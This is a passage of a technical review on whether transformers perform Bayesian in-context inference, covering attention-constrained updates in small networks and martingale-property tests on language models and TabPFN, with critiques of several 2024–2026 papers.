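This is a stronger form of the approximate-Bayesian claim than most considered so far. The values of α and x come from the data, and the restriction to separate contributions comes from how attention works, so the formula has no penalty tuned to match the network's forecasts. The same formula must also account for the attention weights, the vectors and the geometry, which makes a chance match less likely.

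But the feed-forward layer corrects most of the distortion, so the constrained update mainly explains an intermediate result. A network can therefore depart from Bayes partway through its computation and still make nearly Bayesian forecasts.

The restriction affects the forecasts when x is greater than 1/3. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so a token's influence should alternate in sign. With x = 0.5, for example, the process never stays in the same state, so a token that is evidence for state 1 at one step is evidence against it at the next. Because attention weights can't be negative, a single head (one set of attention weights) can't produce this alternation. Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one head had an incomplete belief geometry and predicted worse. Both problems largely disappeared with a second head whose vectors point in the opposite direction.

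I think this is the paper's best evidence. The theory predicts which processes the network will handle poorly and which architectural change will fix the problem, and the experiment tests that change. Limited capacity alone would have predicted only that a larger network does better.

The rest of the derivation depends more on the results. The researchers first noticed the decay in trained networks, then assumed that attention implements the constrained update and derived the exact form of the weights, vectors and embeddings from that assumption. The architecture also doesn't fully determine the formula, because it implies that tokens contribute separately but not that each contributes what Bayes' rule would give for that token alone. For the two coins, the separate contributions that estimate the hidden state with the least squared error shrink by a factor of about 0.58 per toss in long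 sequences, not 0.8, because they account for overlapping evidence. The feed-forward layer can correct for the overlap later, so the network doesn't need this faster decay, but the paper doesn't show why training should produce the slower one.

The networks were also very small, and their sequences had at most ten tokens. In Mess3, every sequence of tokens is possible and the network has to track only three hidden states. The researchers expect more complicated behaviour in deeper networks and note that the detailed correspondence breaks down when the first layer has many heads. A deeper network could also use its later layers to combine partial beliefs, which the one-layer formula doesn't describe.

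### Other constraints on the representation

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) derives the geometry of another possible shortcut, which is to keep a separate belief about each hidden process instead of one joint belief. In the experiments, five processes ran in parallel and each token encoded all their outputs. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. Separate beliefs lose no information if the processes are independent, and in that case the trained networks used about 10 dimensions. When the processes were slightly dependent, the networks still learned separate beliefs first, although this made their predictions somewhat less accurate, and only later used more dimensions. Networks large enough to hold the joint belief did much the same. The theory predicts the shortcut's geometry, but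 the networks' tendency to learn it is an experimental finding and was not derived from the architecture.

For *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers with about 4,000 parameters each on groups of three tokens in random order. One token represents a cause with two possible values, and the other two represent effects that each match it with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. If that probability is 0.8, one effect raises the Bayesian probability of the matching value from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second effect that agrees raises it to 0.941. But after attention, two agreeing effects produce the same signal as one. The architecture imposed the same restriction in Müller, Hollmann and Hutter's experiment with identical coin tosses.

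These networks could work around the averaging because the two effects are different variables. Another part of the activations records which variables have appeared, and averaging shortens that part when two have appeared. The final normalization step divides all the activations by their overall size, so the belief signal grows when that part shrinks. In combinations the researchers withheld from training, the shrinkage was only 67% as large as usual and the forecasts were too cautious. The researchers measured this shortfall first and then traced it to many small misalignments inside the network, so it doesn't follow from the averaging alone.

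Mohammadpour and Franke also intervened on the belief signal. When they added to it after a single effect had appeared in the input, the forecast for the cause shifted, and the forecast for the other effect shifted with it approximately as Bayes' rule requires. A probe could not have shown this link between the two forecasts.

Longer training need not bring such representations closer to the exact beliefs. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 four-layer transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as in the 2024 experiments, and the error of a linear probe kept falling. But when he trained one network for 100 million steps, its probe error eventually rose again. He suggests that the network was approaching the nearest representation it could sustain, and had passed close to the Bayesian one on the way. After seeing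 the error rise, he used a simple model of this idea to predict that it would level off, which it appeared to do. However, the model didn't match the measured curve quantitatively, and nobody has yet derived the representation the network was converging to.

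## Tests on deployed models

Researchers can't measure how far a language model's forecasts are from exact Bayesian forecasts, because the prior behind web text is unknown. But a Bayesian predictor's forecasts must be consistent with one another in certain ways, and researchers can check whether a language model's forecasts meet this requirement using only its output.

### Why the average forecast should stay put

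Let h be the observations so far, x the next one, and y a possible value of the one after that. Suppose someone draws x from the predictor's own forecast and then looks up the new forecast of y. The average of that new forecast over all the possible draws is

Σ p(x | h) × p(y | h, x), with the sum over x

Each term is the probability that x comes next and y follows it, so the sum is the probability that y comes two steps from now. This is true of any predictor that gives probabilities to whole sequences.

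If the data are exchangeable, "x, then y" is exactly as probable as "y, then x". Swapping the two in every term turns the sum into the probability that y comes next:

Σ p(x | h) × p(y | h, x) = p(y | h)

A predictor has the martingale property if its expected next forecast, calculated from its current probabilities, equals its current forecast. A Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior over a coin's bias has this property. After three heads in four tosses, its forecast of heads is 2/3. Another head would raise the forecast to 5/7 and a tail would lower it to 4/7, so the expected next forecast is (2/3)(5/7) + (1/3)(4/7) = 14/21 = 2/3.

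### The 2024 tests

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this property on language models. Their motivating example is a drug trial with 100 patients, in which the company has results for 50 and uses a language model to generate the rest. The order of the patients carries no information, so generating some patients' results first should not shift the expected outcome for the others. If it does, the model's forecasts have changed because of data it made up.

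The tests used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though not every experiment included every model. Each prompt listed real observations, and the model then generated many continuations. One statistic compared average values early and late in the continuations, which should be equal if the model is Bayesian. A second checked whether an outcome resembled the next one more than it resembled later ones, which should not happen in a Bayesian model. A model that produces streaks would fail this check even if its averages stayed constant. The expected range for each statistic came from sampling an exact Bayesian predictor in the same way.

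| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Most models pass; GPT-4 is the main exception |
| The same coins | 50 | 100 | More frequent failures |
| Normally distributed numbers with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | All models tested except GPT-3.5 clearly fail |
| Sentences about a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models tested, both deviate |

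The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Falck and colleagues point out, a model that departs from Bayesian prediction with a small probability at each step will probably do so somewhere in a long sequence. If that probability is 1%, then 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss ones will contain at least one departure. Falck and colleagues therefore rely mainly on short continuations, where the models had few failures on coin tosses but more on the other data.

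They also measured how the models' uncertainty about the coin's bias shrinks as the prompt gets longer. As in predictive Monte Carlo, they measured this uncertainty by the spread of the estimated bias across continuations. For a Bayesian predictor, four times as many observations should roughly halve the spread. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident in short prompts. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate but didn't match it.

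Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. They accept that a transformer might satisfy the martingale property only approximately, so they look for violations larger than an approximation would produce. But their statistics don't measure how much accuracy the model's predictions lose relative to Bayesian ones. They also suggest that instruction tuning, the extra training that makes models follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the larger GPT-3. If so, some of the deviation comes from that extra training rather than from in-context learning itself.

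### Newer models

These models are now several generations old. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using multiple-choice questions. They told each model to answer the same question repeatedly, one letter per line, and each sampled answer became part of the context for the next. Because there are only a few possible answers, they could read the exact probabilities from the model instead of estimating them.

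The violation still appeared, but at the start of the sequence. On a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B's average forecast drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The difference from Falck and colleagues' 2024 results may come from the prompts. Theirs contained at least 50 observations in the experiments above, whereas these contained no earlier answers. When Kim and colleagues started the sequence with five independently sampled answers, the drift shrank. Fine-tuning the models to make early forecasts match later ones reduced it further on all three question sets they used.

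A settled forecast was not necessarily accurate. The table compares how often Llama-3.1-8B chose the right answer when asked once with how often its most frequent answer in a long series was right.

| Question set | Asked once | Long series | Long series after five sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMMLU | 61.2% | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| AI2-ARC | 80.5% | 62.6% | 80.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 50.0% | 78.0% |

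An average forecast can also easily be stable. If a model kept repeating its first answer, its forecast averaged over many runs would never change. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. Their models have only seven or eight billion parameters, so the early drift might differ in the largest current systems.

### Bayesian on average over orderings

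Most transformers receive a positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's position, so the order of the examples can affect a prediction even when it shouldn't. Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025) attribute the martingale violations to these encodings in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*. They claim that the violations shrink like (log n)/n, where n is the number of examples, and that a transformer's predictions are nearly optimal when averaged over all possible orders of the examples.

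The first version of the proof doesn't support this. One of its lemmas treats the martingale property as equivalent to ignoring order, but a predictor can have either property without the other, so explaining order effects does not by itself explain martingale violations. A predictor whose forecast is always halfway between the observed frequency of heads and one half ignores order but fails the martingale test. After three heads in four tosses it forecasts 0.625, and its next forecast will be 0.65 or 0.55, with an expected value of 0.6125. A predictor that moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each tail gives recent tosses more weight than old ones but passes the test, because from a forecast f its expected next forecast is 0.9f + 0.1f = f.

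The main theorem also measures violations by the change in expected log probability from one position to the next, which can be nonzero even for an exact Bayesian predictor. With the uniform-prior coin, the entropy of the forecast after three heads in four tosses is 0.918 bits, and another head lowers it to 0.863. The theorem would count this drop as a violation of 0.055 bits, even though the predictor satisfies the martingale property exactly. Although the theorem is stated as an exact rate, its explicit formula is only an upper bound, which a network with no violations would also satisfy.

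Federico Torrielli raises further objections in his blog post *"Bayesian in expectation" is not a theorem (yet)* (2025). The claim that transformers are "Bayesian in expectation" rests on an equation in which knowing the order of the data makes their shortest description longer on average, but extra information can lengthen it by at most a small constant. The experiments on GPT-3 used only sequences of up to 198 symbols, with equal numbers of ones and zeros. They compared the log probabilities of single observed tokens, which doesn't test whether the average forecast stays constant. Chlon and colleagues also removed a repeating pattern from the measurements and smoothed them before fitting the (log n)/n curve, which is hard to distinguish from 1/n over that range of lengths.

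Torrielli goes too far in one objection, when he says that a simple check refutes the paper's bound on total log loss for coin tosses. The code in his check omits the bits needed to transmit the observed frequency, which makes it shorter on average than the entropy of the data, and no usable code can be that short. The bound is correct but loose. The Bayesian predictor's total excess loss grows by about half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles, whereas the bound allows the transformer's to grow slightly faster than the square root of the number of tosses. A network could therefore satisfy the bound and still have far more excess loss than the Bayesian predictor.

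### What the average leaves out

A revised version of the paper drops this reasoning and builds on log loss instead. For a prompt whose examples could come in any order, it proves that

average gap to Bayes over the orders = gap of the averaged forecast + cost of using one order

The last term can't be negative. Like Wakayama and Suzuki's identity, this holds for every predictor, but it measures the penalty for order effects in bits.

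For coin tosses, the averaged forecasts of the language model Qwen2.5-7B were close to those of a Bayesian predictor that starts with half an imaginary head and half an imaginary tail. The gap was 0.011 bits after 4 tosses and 0.002 after 256. With four possible symbols it was larger, at 0.116 and 0.005 bits. A uniform prior fits about as well in both cases, so the results don't determine which prior better describes the model's forecasts. Forecasting the raw frequency did much worse after four tosses, but it is a weak baseline because it often gives zero probability to possible outcomes. By 256 tosses it was as good as the Bayesian predictors.

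Chlon and colleagues also restarted the position count at each example, so that the model no longer received the example's place in the list. The variance of its forecasts across orders fell about 21-fold, while the log loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. This is good evidence that position information causes the order effects. They also trained small transformers from scratch, and the effects disappeared in the one without a positional encoding, which they had designed to be unable to distinguish the orders. Neither experiment tests the martingale property.

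Suppose a model forecasts heads with probability 0.40 for two of the four possible orders of three heads and one tail, and with probability 0.933 for the other two. The average is 0.667, which matches the Bayesian forecast under a uniform prior, so the model is Bayesian in expectation. But a user has only one prompt, and the model's forecast for that prompt differs from the Bayesian one by either 0.21 or 0.45 bits. The theory doesn't predict which orders will get the low forecast. Being Bayesian on average explains the forecast for a single prompt only to the extent that using one order, instead of averaging over all four, adds little error.

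How much a model's forecasts improve when averaged over different orders of the prompt's contents depends on the task. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, averaging Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts over 16 orders of the worked examples reduced the log loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212 nats. Of the 359 questions that the averaged forecast got wrong, 319 were wrong in every order, so order effects can't be the main cause of those errors. When the prompt contained separate pieces of evidence for a factual question, averaging reduced the log loss by 0.104 nats per token for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.010 for the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B. The theory provides a way to measure this tenfold difference but did not predict it. An improvement from averaging also isn't evidence for or against Bayesian inference, because averaging improves the expected log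 loss of any predictor whose forecasts vary with order.

### What passing and failing can show

A predictor that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new toss passes the martingale test exactly. It isn't Bayesian for a coin of fixed bias, because its estimate would keep fluctuating even after a million tosses. Many non-Bayesian predictors can therefore pass the test.

Failing the test is more informative, but it rules out only a Bayesian predictor that treats the data as exchangeable. In the earlier example of two coins that someone occasionally swaps, an exact Bayesian predictor fails. After one head, its forecast of another head is 0.644, but its expected forecast for the toss after that is 0.615. The forecast drifts towards one half because old evidence about which coin is in use becomes less reliable.

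Text often contains sequences whose order matters. A list of zeros and ones on a web page may follow a pattern, be sorted, or come from a person trying to look random. A model that gives these possibilities some weight should let order affect its forecasts, even if the experimenter knows that the list in the prompt came from a coin. Falck and colleagues' result counts against the claim that language models treat such prompts as exchangeable, but not against every Bayesian account of the models.

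*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion, citing the same violations as a sign that the models' predictions are incoherent. But a model that generates tokens one at a time assigns a probability to every sequence, and its forecasts are exactly the conditional probabilities those imply. The first half of the martingale derivation therefore holds for all such models, and only the swap can fail.

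This defence can accommodate any result. If the entire sequence is the latent task and the model's own distribution over sequences is the prior, then every language model is exactly Bayesian, whatever it outputs. An appeal to another prior is therefore untestable unless someone restricts that prior before looking at the results.

One possible restriction is the weaker symmetry that Aswadi and colleagues use for Markov chains. Under this symmetry, the probability of a sequence depends only on its first symbol and on how many times each transition from one symbol to the next occurs. For example, with H for heads and T for tails, HHTH and HTHH both start with H and contain the same three transitions. A Bayesian predictor of this kind must therefore make the same forecast after both, but it may make a different one after HHHT. If a language model failed this test, the result would rule out a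 much wider class of priors.

Another way is to predict how the violation should change. If the drift comes from uncertainty about whether order matters, a prompt that credibly describes the data as independent tosses of one coin should reduce it. If the drift stayed the same, explaining it by a different prior would be much less convincing. The drug company needs forecasts that don't depend on the order of the patients, so the reason for the dependence doesn't matter to it.

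A third option is to track a fixed claim instead of the next token. A Bayesian's expected future probability for the claim equals the present one, whether or not the data are exchangeable. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests this in language models by recording the probability that a model gives to an answer before and after reasoning, then fitting a line that predicts the change from the starting value. For a Bayesian, the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that reasoning tends to push the model further towards the side it started on, which the paper calls belief entrenchment.

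This avoids the problem of exchangeability but creates another. The slope depends on the outcomes of many real questions, while Bayes' rule only constrains what a predictor expects under its own probabilities. Suppose a Bayesian gives probability 0.9 to each of a set of claims, of which only 60% are true, then learns the truth about each. Its probabilities will fall by 0.3 on average, and an observer who knew it was overconfident could have predicted that. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) avoids this problem when it tests transformers trained on gambling-machine problems, where an agent must find the most rewarding of several actions. The test draws future actions and rewards from the transformer's own predictions, then checks whether the average probability of each action has changed.

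### TabPFN, a deployed model with a known prior

TabPFN is a transformer that predicts missing entries in tables, and Aswadi and colleagues call it the current state of the art for small real-world tables. Its developers trained it, like the networks of Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, on artificial datasets drawn from a prior they chose. The rows of each dataset are exchangeable by construction, so if TabPFN fails a valid martingale test, the messy statistics of text can't be the cause. Positional encoding is also an unlikely cause, because *TabMGP* says that the model's predictions don't depend on row order by design.

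However, researchers know the prior only in the sense that they can sample from it. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so they can't measure how far the model's predictions are from the exact Bayesian ones. They therefore use coherence tests here too.

*Position* (2025), which argues for prior-fitted networks, the family that includes TabPFN, reports a first exploration of whether their forecasts satisfy the martingale property. The researchers repeatedly sampled outcomes from the networks' forecasts and added them to the data. The average standard deviation of the forecasts fell slightly over the first few steps and then levelled off. The researchers count the early fall as a violation of the property and the later stability as agreement with it.

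If the test averaged the standard deviations of separate forecasts, as the description suggests, the early fall doesn't violate the martingale property. For the uniform-prior coin after three heads in four tosses, the standard deviation of the next outcome is 0.471. After one more simulated toss, it is 0.452 if the toss is heads and 0.495 if it is tails, for a probability-weighted average of 0.466. The average forecast hasn't changed, but the separate forecasts are, on average, slightly more definite, as they should be with more data. Testing the martingale property would require averaging the forecasts first and then taking the standard deviation of the result.

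TabPFN predicts one column of a table from the others, so an experimenter who wants to add simulated rows also needs a source for the other columns, which are the inputs. The choice of source is harmless if the inputs alone carry no information about how the predicted column depends on them. If the prior does connect the inputs to that relationship, as a prior over causal models can, then rows drawn from the wrong distribution may shift the average forecast of even an exact Bayesian predictor.

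Even a properly measured drift would be hard to interpret without knowing how much drift a good approximation should show. Falck and colleagues got a standard for comparison by running an exact Bayesian predictor through the same procedure, which isn't possible with TabPFN's prior. Researchers could get a rough standard by training the same architecture on a simpler prior with a computable posterior, then measuring the model's drift and how far its predictions are from the exact Bayesian ones.
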